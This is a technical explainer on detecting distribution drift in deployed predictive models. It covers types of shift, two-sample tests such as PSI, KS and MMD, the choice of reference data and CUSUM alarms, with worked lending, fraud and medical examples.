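# Detecting distribution drift in deployed AI models through continuous monitoring and stress testing

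## What can change after a model is deployed

A predictive model is a function, fitted to past cases, that turns an input into a prediction. A lender's model might take a loan application and return the probability that the applicant will default. Developers first evaluate the model on past cases that they kept out of the fitting. They then deploy it, which means using it on new cases, and the world that produces those cases keeps changing. Distribution drift, or drift, is a change over time in the pattern that the cases follow. Continuous monitoring means checking the model's data and predictions for such changes while it is in use. In a stress test, developers try the model under deliberately difficult or altered conditions before those conditions arise in use.

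A test score depends on the test data as much as on the model. Write X for the input, Y for the correct answer (the field calls it the label) and f for the model. A loss ℓ(Y, f(X)) puts a number on how wrong one prediction is; the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's expected loss is the average of that number over the distribution P from which the cases come:

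L(P) = E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

A test score estimates how well a model performs on the distribution that the test data came from. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on a different distribution. According to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), textbook methods assume that the training and test distributions are identical. The book gives the counterexample of a spam filter that took a few years to build, by which time the spam may have changed.

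### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and correct answer. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the upper equation, P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is how probable each answer is given the input. In the lower equation, P(Y) is how common each answer is, and P(X|Y) is how common each input is among cases with that answer. Both equations always hold, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends the upper one for predicting effects from causes and the lower one for predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Drift changes at least one of these factors, and the common names for types of drift depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

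**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is, but not the risk for a person whose habits stay the same. A model that has captured P(Y|X) correctly therefore needs no correction, but most models only approximate it. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve fits well in some regions and badly in others, so its expected loss rises if the new cases are concentrated where it fits badly.

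**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a bank's model flags 80% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. When 10% of payments are fraudulent, the model's precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) is 47%. If fraud falls to 2% of payments and the fraudsters' methods stay the same, precision drops to 14%, even though the model still flags the same share of each type of payment. Accuracy rises slightly, from 89% to 89.8%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, prefer to monitor recall (the share of frauds that the model catches) and specificity (the share of genuine payments that it lets through) because, unlike precision and accuracy, they don't depend on how common fraud is.

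**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the correct answer for a given input changes, or its probability does. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who reads property news while looking for an apartment. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, and articles on holiday homes are not. After the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being relevant, although the articles themselves have not changed.

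These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y) / P(X), so when fraud becomes more or less common, the probability that a particular payment is fraud usually changes too. Label shift still has its own name because it is easier to correct. Storkey explains that an analyst who knows the new frequencies can put them into Bayes' rule in place of the old ones and keep the rest of the model.

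Real changes also often belong to more than one category. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) analysed a benchmark with five documented change points and found that both the inputs and their relation to the labels changed at every one. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that when the new labels are unknown, even the two pure cases can be impossible to tell apart from data alone, so the analyst also needs to know what causes what.

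The distinction still matters because the right response depends on the kind of change. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a change of rule raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%, while retraining after a pure covariate shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Drift also varies in pace. Gama and colleagues give the examples of a replacement sensor with a different calibration, which changes the data abruptly, and a sensor that slowly wears out, which changes the data in small steps. Some writers exclude predictable changes from drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept rather than as drift. That definition suits a model that takes the date as an input. But a monitor that compares July's data with January's will still find a difference, so for monitoring it is more useful to define drift as any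 change in P(X,Y) over time, predictable or not.

The terminology is inconsistent because two research communities developed it separately. One studied the mismatch between training and test data. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000, and a 2006 workshop led to the book on dataset shift. The other studied learning from continuous data streams, and its term "concept drift" goes back to work by Schlimmer and Granger in 1986 and by Widmer and Kubat in 1996. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "dataset shift" as the common name for every type of change, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), but usage still varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X,Y), "real drift" to a change in P(Y|X), and "virtual drift" to a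 change in P(X). Others call virtual drift "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for real drift, according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift". Anyone who sees a "concept drift" alert on a dashboard should check which distribution the tool tests.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a lender's model is right for 95% of applicants in group A, who have long credit histories, and for 75% of those in group B, who have short ones. Group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B makes up 20%, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. Three things might then happen.

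| What happens | Share of A | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy | Do the inputs differ from before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 95% | 75% | 91% | No |
| The mix of applicants changes | 50% | 95% | 75% | 85% | Yes |
| The relation changes within A | 80% | 80% | 75% | 79% | No |
| The inputs change harmlessly within A | 80% | 95% | 75% | 91% | Yes |

In the second row, the lender has advertised to younger people, and the model performs as well as before on each group. In the third, living costs have risen, so applicants in A default more often than before at the same recorded income, although the applications have not changed. In the last row, many applicants in A have switched from the branch to a phone app, and the model is equally accurate on both. A monitor that tracks only inputs would raise an alarm over the switch to the app but miss the rise in defaults,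 which is the costliest change in the table.

A formula in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the two sources of loss. Let Z₀(x) be the average loss at input x under the old relation and Z₁(x) the same under the new one, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and the new inputs. Then:

L(P₁) − L(P₀) = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The bracket is the accuracy lost because the inputs changed, and the last term is the accuracy lost because the relation changed. If only the mix changes, the bracket is 6 percentage points and the last term is zero. If only the relation changes, the bracket is zero and the last term is 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. If both change, accuracy falls by 13.5 points to 77.5%. The mix accounts for 6 of those points and the relation for 7.5, because group A now makes up only half of the applicants. The total is therefore less than 18 points, the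 sum of the two losses measured separately.

The second row describes a changed mix of groups, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls sub-population shift. It is covariate shift only if the inputs reveal each case's group. If the lender does not record the length of a credit history, applicants from A and B may look identical on file, and a new mix then changes P(Y|X) as well.

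Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, also conclude from a review of practice that neither a change in inputs nor the lack of one proves whether a model is still accurate. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, shows this by introducing controlled, artificial drift into about 590,000 real card and online transactions and running a set of monitors that used no labels. The monitors detected covariate shift and mixed drift in every monitoring window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. They could not have detected it, because inputs alone provably do not determine accuracy.

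### Changes that resemble drift

A software fault can produce the same figures as a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them really will leave. Alternatively, a table join may have failed, so the software could not match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros. Those users are as active and loyal as before. In the recorded data, the fault looks like concept drift, because "zero activity" no longer goes with leaving as often as it did. The researchers simulated such a fault and then estimated the model's score with a standard method that assumes a change in the population. The estimate was off by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1,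 whereas assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of 0.09.

The remedy for a fault is to repair the pipeline, because a model retrained on the faulty records would learn the fault. However, the line between faults and drift is not sharp. Gama and colleagues give a worn sensor as an example of drift, but by Leest and colleagues' definitions it would be a measurement problem.

The model itself may also change. Expected loss depends on the model f as well as the data distribution P, so a new version, or a silent update by an outside vendor, can change every score even when the data has not drifted. *TRACE* (2026) considers a hospital that replaces its model and must not perform worse for its existing patients. Its method splits the change in error into a part due to the new model and a part due to the shift in the data. An operator who logs the model version with each prediction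 can at least tell when the model was replaced.

Measured accuracy also varies by chance. If true accuracy is 91% and someone scores 200 cases a week, the standard error of the weekly figure is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, so weekly results between 87% and 95% are unremarkable. With 2,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 90% to 92%. Drift detectors sometimes mistake this kind of noise for change. In Oda's simulations, DDM, a widely used detector that monitors a model's error rate, raised an alarm in 80% of the runs on data that never changed.

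### Labels, calibration and discrimination

Every accuracy figure so far requires labels, and after deployment these arrive late. Suppose a lender counts a borrower as in default after three missed monthly payments. The lender cannot label a loan granted on 1 March as a default before June. If the relationship between applications and defaults changed on 1 March, the lender would make three months of decisions before seeing the first evidence of the change.

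This interval between a prediction and its label is the label delay. Solozobov calls the time it leaves uncovered the "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical outcomes. Oda's monitor needed 1,300 cases to detect a change in the relation when labels were prompt, 2,300 when they were 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 cases late, so the wait grew by exactly the label delay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports that an alarm based on outcomes never went off for a mental-health model once labels were a month late. But the simulation ran for 20 steps and the delay took up 18 of them, so a longer run might well have triggered the alarm.

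Some labels never become available. A lender does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and Prati and de Faria warn that a score computed only on accepted cases can be biased. Acting on a prediction can also prevent anyone from checking whether it was correct. A bank that blocks a flagged payment may never find out whether the customer would have disputed it.

Once labels arrive, analysts can check a model's predicted probabilities for two separate kinds of error, in calibration and in discrimination. **Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of a complication, about 20 of them should have one; if only 10 do, the model overestimates the risk. **Discrimination** is the ability to rank cases with the event above cases without it. Analysts often measure it by AUROC, which *Performance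 evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defines as the probability that an individual with the event has a higher estimate than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model ranks no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks perfectly. If a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the complication and a patient with 10% does not, the model has ranked them correctly. Doubling the predictions to 60% and 20% keeps the same order, so AUROC does not change, but calibration does.

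Medical researchers check calibration less often than discrimination. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models had a reported measure of discrimination and 36% had a reported measure of calibration. Researchers commonly summarize calibration with an intercept and a slope. The intercept reflects systematic over- or underestimation and is ideally 0. The slope is ideally 1, and *Tipping the Balance* (2026) explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

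For monitoring, the gap matters most under label shift. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases with the event above cases without it, regardless of how many there are of each. If a disease becomes half as common and its signs stay the same, the model's predicted risks become too high. AUROC does not change, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would miss the problem.

### What a monitor can observe

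Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in use: 37 academic publications and 57 items of gray literature, mostly preprints and the websites of monitoring tools. Four groups of the signals they catalogue matter most for drift in a predictive model. A monitor usually compares these signals with reference data, a stored sample from validation or early use.

| Signal | Example | When it is available | What it can reveal |
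|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' recorded incomes | At once | Covariate shift, some label shift, some data faults |
| Outputs | Share of applications scored as high risk | At once | Changes that move the predictions |
| Telemetry (operating data recorded as the system runs) | Missing inputs, late data, error messages | At once | Software and pipeline faults |
| Labels | Defaults and repayments | After the label delay, or never | Lost accuracy, concept drift, lost calibration |

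Practitioners rely heavily on signals that are available immediately. Changes in inputs and outputs are among the properties that the 94 sources monitor most often, while concept drift comes last, with two sources. That count somewhat overstates the neglect, since many other sources compare predictions with labels and would detect the damage from concept drift without using the term. Still, 15 sources report late or missing labels as a problem, and only eight offer any way to deal with it. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that it is difficult to trace a problem to the component that caused it. The streaming service faces this difficulty because its falling activity has two possible explanations.

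There is little evidence that these monitoring methods and tools work. Of the 78 sources that present one, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. The other 45 offer no formal evaluation, and 42 of those are gray literature, mostly websites where suppliers describe their own products.

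## Comparing new data with reference data

When monitoring cannot wait for labels, it usually compares a batch of new data with a stored set of reference data. This is called a two-sample test, and its null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The analyst chooses a significance level, often 5%, and computes a statistic, a number that grows with the difference between the samples. The analyst then calculates the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below the chosen level. A valid test at the 5% level therefore raises a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. The common methods differ mainly in which statistic they use, and every statistic misses some kinds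 of change.

### The population stability index

Banks often monitor credit models with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a variable, such as income or the model's score, into B bins and works out the share of cases in each. If r_j is the share of the reference data in bin j and s_j is the share of the new data, then:

PSI = Σ_j (s_j − r_j) × ln(s_j / r_j)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a lender sets four income bins so that each holds 25% of the reference applicants, and new applicants fall into them in shares of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. The two middle bins add nothing, and the outer two give:

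PSI = 0.10 × ln(0.35/0.25) + (−0.10) × ln(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.034 + 0.051 = 0.085

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. Lewis recommended no action for a PSI below 0.10, investigation for a value between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly rebuilding the model for a value above 0.25. Other practitioners set a single alarm at 0.2. The lender would take no action under either rule.

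These thresholds ignore sample size. Two random samples almost never match exactly, so PSI is usually above zero even without drift. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses a standard approximation: with n new cases, m reference cases and no drift, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so:

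Expected PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, a batch of 50 and a very large reference set, the expected PSI without drift is 9/50 = 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. By the same approximation, with four bins, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.16 in 5% of batches of 50 and above 0.04 in 5% of batches of 200. The lender's PSI of 0.085 would therefore be unremarkable in a batch of 50 but strong evidence of change in a batch of 200.

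Potgieter and colleagues simulated how a fixed PSI threshold performs. With ten bins and batches of 50, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches that had not drifted. With batches of 500 and a real shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. The second result is less serious because the true index for that shift was 0.1, which Lewis would have treated as a reason to investigate rather than rebuild.

A threshold that fits the sample size is easy to find. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do it by drawing many random batches of the same size as the new data from the reference shares, computing PSI for each, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

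PSI has other weaknesses that a better threshold does not fix. It ignores movement within a bin. It also ignores the order of the bins, so in the lender's example a shift from the lowest income bin to the next would count as much as an equal shift from the lowest to the highest. And if a bin is empty in one sample, PSI is infinite. Software often replaces the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a bin holds 3% of the reference data and none of the batch, replacing the zero with 0.01% means that bin alone adds 0.17 to the PSI.

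### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For each value z, it takes the share of each sample at or below z. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

In the lender's example, 25%, 50% and 75% of reference applicants fall at or below the tops of the first three bins, compared with 35%, 60% and 85% of new applicants, so D is at least 0.10. For a continuous variable and a large reference set, the 5% significance threshold for a batch of n applicants is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.19 for a batch of 50 and 0.096 for a batch of 200. A gap of 0.10 is therefore again not significant in the smaller batch and barely significant in the larger one.

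The KS test requires values that have an order, which rules out variables such as the channel through which a customer applies (branch, website, phone or marketing call), an example given by du Pisanie and colleagues. They also show that the test can detect very small changes in very large samples. If the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, while the PSI is 0.0001. Few lenders would care about a change this small, and a statistically significant change need not be harmful. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose a different null hypothesis, that no category's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank sets in advance.

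### Maximum mean discrepancy

PSI and KS each test one variable at a time. Suppose high earners used to ask for large loans and low earners for small ones, and the pattern then reverses without changing the overall distribution of incomes or of loan sizes. No test on either variable alone can detect this change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables together. According to *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), Gretton and colleagues introduced it in 2012. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are two different reference cases, and y and y′ are two different new ones, then:

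MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

When both samples come from the same distribution, cases are about as similar across the samples as within them, so MMD² is close to zero. If average similarity is 0.60 within the reference data, 0.62 within the new data and 0.55 between the two, MMD² is 0.12. A permutation test shows whether that is larger than chance would usually produce. The analyst pools the cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes MMD² and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one.

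Exact MMD compares every pair of cases, so ten times as much data requires about a hundred times as much computation. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested MMD on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They could run the exact version only on subsamples of 3,000 rows, at about 36 seconds per comparison. An approximation called random Fourier features took 2.7 seconds on batches of about 2.75 million rows.

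MMD also depends on σ, which sets how close two cases must be to count as similar. Analysts often set σ to the median distance between cases. That distance combines all the variables, so a change in one of many may barely affect it, and MMD can miss a shift that a KS test on that variable would easily detect.

### A classifier that separates old from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell new cases from reference cases. The analyst labels reference cases 0 and new cases 1, trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than guessing, so with equal numbers of reference and new cases, the test compares accuracy with 50%. On 200 held-out cases, the classifier must get at least 113 right to show a difference at the 5% level. On 2,000, an accuracy of about 52% is enough.

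The method handles many variables together and also points to what has changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, inspected the images that their classifier most confidently assigned to the new sample, and discovered a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Many of the images they inspected were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. A KS comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

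The main weakness of the classifier two-sample test is that it needs a lot of data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) advises against it for small data sets, because the cases used to train the classifier can't also be used for the test. A poor classifier may also miss a real difference. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) reduces this second problem with a modified test, which detected blur, distortion and noise in images more often than the ordinary version, even with a weak classifier.

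### Testing the model's own outputs

A deployed model already reduces each case to a prediction, and the monitor can compare the predictions instead of the inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed when this works. Under label shift, a fixed model treats each type of case as it did before. Writing ŷ for the prediction, p for the reference distribution and q for the new one:

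q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The fraud model from earlier flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 10% of genuine ones. When 10% of payments are fraudulent, it flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of all payments. When fraud falls to 2%, it flags 11.4%. An analyst who sees only the drop to 11.4% can solve for the new fraud rate without any labels from the new period: (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 2%.

The calculation requires three assumptions. The change must be pure label shift. Every type of case in the new data must also occur in the reference data. And the model's answers must differ enough between types for their frequencies to be estimated, so a model that flagged 10% of both kinds of payment would be useless here. With more than two classes, the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer to each type of case, must be invertible.

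The first assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose fraud stays at 10% of payments, but fraudsters change their methods and the model now catches only 40% of it. The share of flagged payments drops to 13%, and the formula gives a fraud rate of 4.3%. The test would correctly detect a change, but the bank would conclude that fraud had more than halved when the model was in fact missing more of it.

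If an unchanged model's outputs change, its inputs must have changed, but stable outputs are much weaker evidence that the inputs are stable, because many different inputs lead to the same prediction. du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift in opposite directions, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it. The average prediction stays the same, so an analyst who tracks only that average misses both shifts. No test on inputs or outputs alone can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

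### False alarms across many features

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often common detectors raise alarms when there is no drift. The study simulated 30 days of monitoring with the Adult Income data, a set of census records with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI) used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The table compares Singh's alarm counts, averaged over five runs, with what the chi-square approximation predicts if the 14 features are independent and a PSI above the threshold on any one feature triggers an alarm.

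| Batch size | Expected PSI of one feature | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

The approximation explains why larger batches produce fewer alarms, but not the number of alarms at batch sizes of 100 and above. Part of the gap arises because the approximation underestimates false alarms in small samples. For ten bins and a batch of 100, it puts the chance of PSI reaching 0.25 without drift at 0.3%, while Potgieter and colleagues' simulation puts it at 0.9%. Sparse bins may explain more of the gap, because a nearly empty bin can inflate PSI. Most people in the Adult data have no capital gains, for example, so that column does not divide into ten equal bins. Singh's advice to use PSI only with batches above about 200 is reasonable for this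 data set, but a bank with rarer categories could need larger batches.

The classifier test raised three false alarms per 30 days at a batch size of 50 and 0.4 at 200. KS and MMD raised fewer than one at every batch size. Singh also shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years to test which methods would detect a real change. KS raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and the classifier on up to 46%. MMD, with its default settings, detected almost nothing, as one might expect when only one of 14 features changes.

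The low KS count is surprising, because testing many features normally produces more false alarms. If each of 14 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one each day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, which gives about 15 alarm days out of 30. Features that move together would lower that number, but probably not to 0.4. Singh used the Alibi Detect library, whose KS detector corrects for the number of tests by default, and this may explain the low count.

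The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test uses a level of 0.05/14 = 0.36%, and the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. In a batch of 200, a KS gap must reach about 0.126 instead of 0.096 to be significant. Singh's tables list identical false-alarm counts for KS and MMD with and without the correction, so they provide no evidence of its effect.

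The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/K, and flags that feature and all those before it. In a simulation with 20 features, five of which drifted, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found all five with this method once the drift was large enough, and flagged no features when there was no drift. Neither correction, applied to a single day's tests, accounts for the additional false alarms from repeating the tests every day.

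### Images and text

An image has thousands of pixels, and a shift rarely shows in any one of them. Analysts therefore usually run the tests on an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the image or text. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the choice of representation affects the result, because an embedding can discard the feature that has changed.

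Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these choices. They altered the MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. Running a KS test on each of the model's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, worked best. With 1,000 new images, this detected 70% of the shifts, against 54% for KS tests on the raw pixels and 51% for the classifier that separates old images from new. With 100 images, the detection rates were 47%, 36% and 21%. The researchers were surprised that testing each number separately did about as well as testing all of them together with MMD.

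Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2026, and their detection rates were on average within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original ones. They also found that detection depended heavily on the type of shift. When an attacker slightly altered CIFAR-10 images to mislead a model, KS tests on 1,000 images detected none of the shifts and MMD detected 7%.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares detection methods on real rather than simulated shifts. Almansour and Tonguz trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on the harder collection. They then compared embeddings in batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with batch size, but the methods differed widely. The Cramér–von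 Mises test, which resembles KS but adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest, detected most shifts with only 16 images. A detector based on Hellinger distance, which compares the shares in each bin, often missed them at that size.

These rates cover only batches that had shifted. A detector that raised an alarm every time would score 100%, so the ranking is incomplete without the false-alarm rate on ordinary images. The researchers did measure false alarms for methods that judge one image at a time. When set to catch 95% of the shifted images, these methods also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

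### Choosing the reference data

Every result so far depends on what the new data are compared with. The training set is a poor choice for tests on outputs, because a model is usually more confident about cases it was trained on, and new cases will look different even without drift. Lipton and colleagues used separate validation data instead. Data from the first weeks of use are another option if someone has checked that the model worked well then. Otherwise the monitor will treat an existing fault as normal.

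The two samples must also be selected in the same way. At Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues inserted artificial drift into part of the data and compared 50 successive batches with a fixed reference set. KS tests on individual columns raised an alarm for every batch, whether or not it had drifted. Two columns of identification numbers appear to have caused this. The reference sample was the first 10,000 rows of one table, while each new sample was the first 20,000 rows of a batch. The KS gap between the samples was about 0.20 for the identifiers, but only 0.06 for the column that had actually drifted. The researchers have not yet tested whether the identifiers or the sampling caused the alarms, but removing such columns and drawing both samples at random would guard against either.

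They had more success with approximate MMD, whose threshold they set using 29 batches without inserted drift. It detected 80% of the batches with strong drift and raised false alarms on 3% of the others, although they had also used some of those others to set the threshold. It detected none of the weak drift, which changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

A reference set can stay fixed or move forward with time. Suppose half a percentage point of the lender's applicants moves from one outer income bin to the other each week. After 20 weeks, the shares have gone from 25% in every bin to the 35%, 25%, 25% and 15% of the earlier example. PSI has risen to 0.085 against the fixed reference but has never exceeded 0.0003 against the previous week, so a monitor with a moving reference would miss the whole change. A moving reference is better suited to dating a sudden change, or to a process in which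 old data are no longer relevant. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes the reference data for its text classifiers so that the baseline cannot drift too, which requires a calibration period at the start.

Seasonal changes make it harder to use a fixed reference. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model trained in August to recognize pneumonia from chest X-rays. It predicts pneumonia for 0.1% of patients in August and 5% by January. Comparing new data with August's will raise an alarm every winter, whether or not that winter is unusual. Comparing with the previous January is more useful, but it requires a year of history and assumes that the previous January was normal. Pooling the whole year avoids that assumption, but the threshold must then tolerate ordinary seasonal differences, so it can miss an abnormal change of the same size.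 Daily cycles can cause similar problems. One of the Trendyol batches set off every test although it contained no inserted drift, which the researchers attribute to the daily rhythm of shopping traffic.

Pooling can also hide a change in a small group. Suppose 5% of the lender's applicants are recent immigrants, whose incomes were originally spread evenly across the same four bins as everyone else's. Then 20% of this group move from the top bin to the bottom one. Within the group, PSI is 0.44, well above any customary threshold. Across all applicants, the shares in the top and bottom bins each change by one percentage point, and PSI is 0.0008. To detect such changes, the lender has to test each group separately against its own reference data. But a batch of 1,000 applicants contains only about 50 from this group, and with four bins, a PSI of 0.06 is normal for a sample that small even without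 drift. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm.

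## Raising an alarm on a continuous stream

Repeating a statistical test raises the chance of at least one false alarm above the level set for a single test. Suppose a lender runs a two-sample test at the 5% level every day, each time on a fresh batch. If the distribution never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the first one comes after 20 days on average.

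Testing a growing sample instead, such as all cases since January, has the same flaw, although false alarms accumulate more slowly because successive samples overlap. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. The analyst tested the accumulating data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, which produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies. With unlimited data, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

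The lender could divide the 5% by 365 to limit the chance of any false alarm in a year. But in a batch of 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap would have to reach 0.155 instead of 0.096 to trigger an alarm. Each test would also ignore earlier batches, so a small shift that shows up weakly every day for a month might never trigger one. Sequential methods solve this second problem by carrying evidence forward from case to case.

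Two quantities describe how a sequential method performs. The average run length is the average number of cases between false alarms. The detection delay is the number of cases between the start of a change and the alarm. A lower threshold shortens both, so an operator can usually get faster detection only by accepting more false alarms.

### CUSUM step by step

The statistician Ewan Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Researchers have since applied it to many other processes, including AI systems that read chest X-rays. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose a model's error rate has been 10%, and its operator wants to know if it rises to 20%. The score starts at zero, and each labelled case updates it in three steps:

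1. Divide the probability of the result at the new error rate by its probability at the old one, and take the logarithm. An error gives ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693, and a correct answer gives ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
2. Add this number to the score. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm if the score has reached the threshold.

In symbols, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of result x_n at the old and new rates:

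S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + ln[p₁(x_n) / p₀(x_n)])

An error raises the score from zero to 0.693, two correct answers lower it to 0.458, and another error raises it to 1.151. While the error rate stays at 10%, the score falls by 0.037 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it rises by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.0444 per case. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, the delay is therefore about 6.9/0.0444 = 156 labelled cases. The true average is nearer 140, because this estimate ignores the reset, which prevents some early losses. Any delay in obtaining labels adds to the wait.

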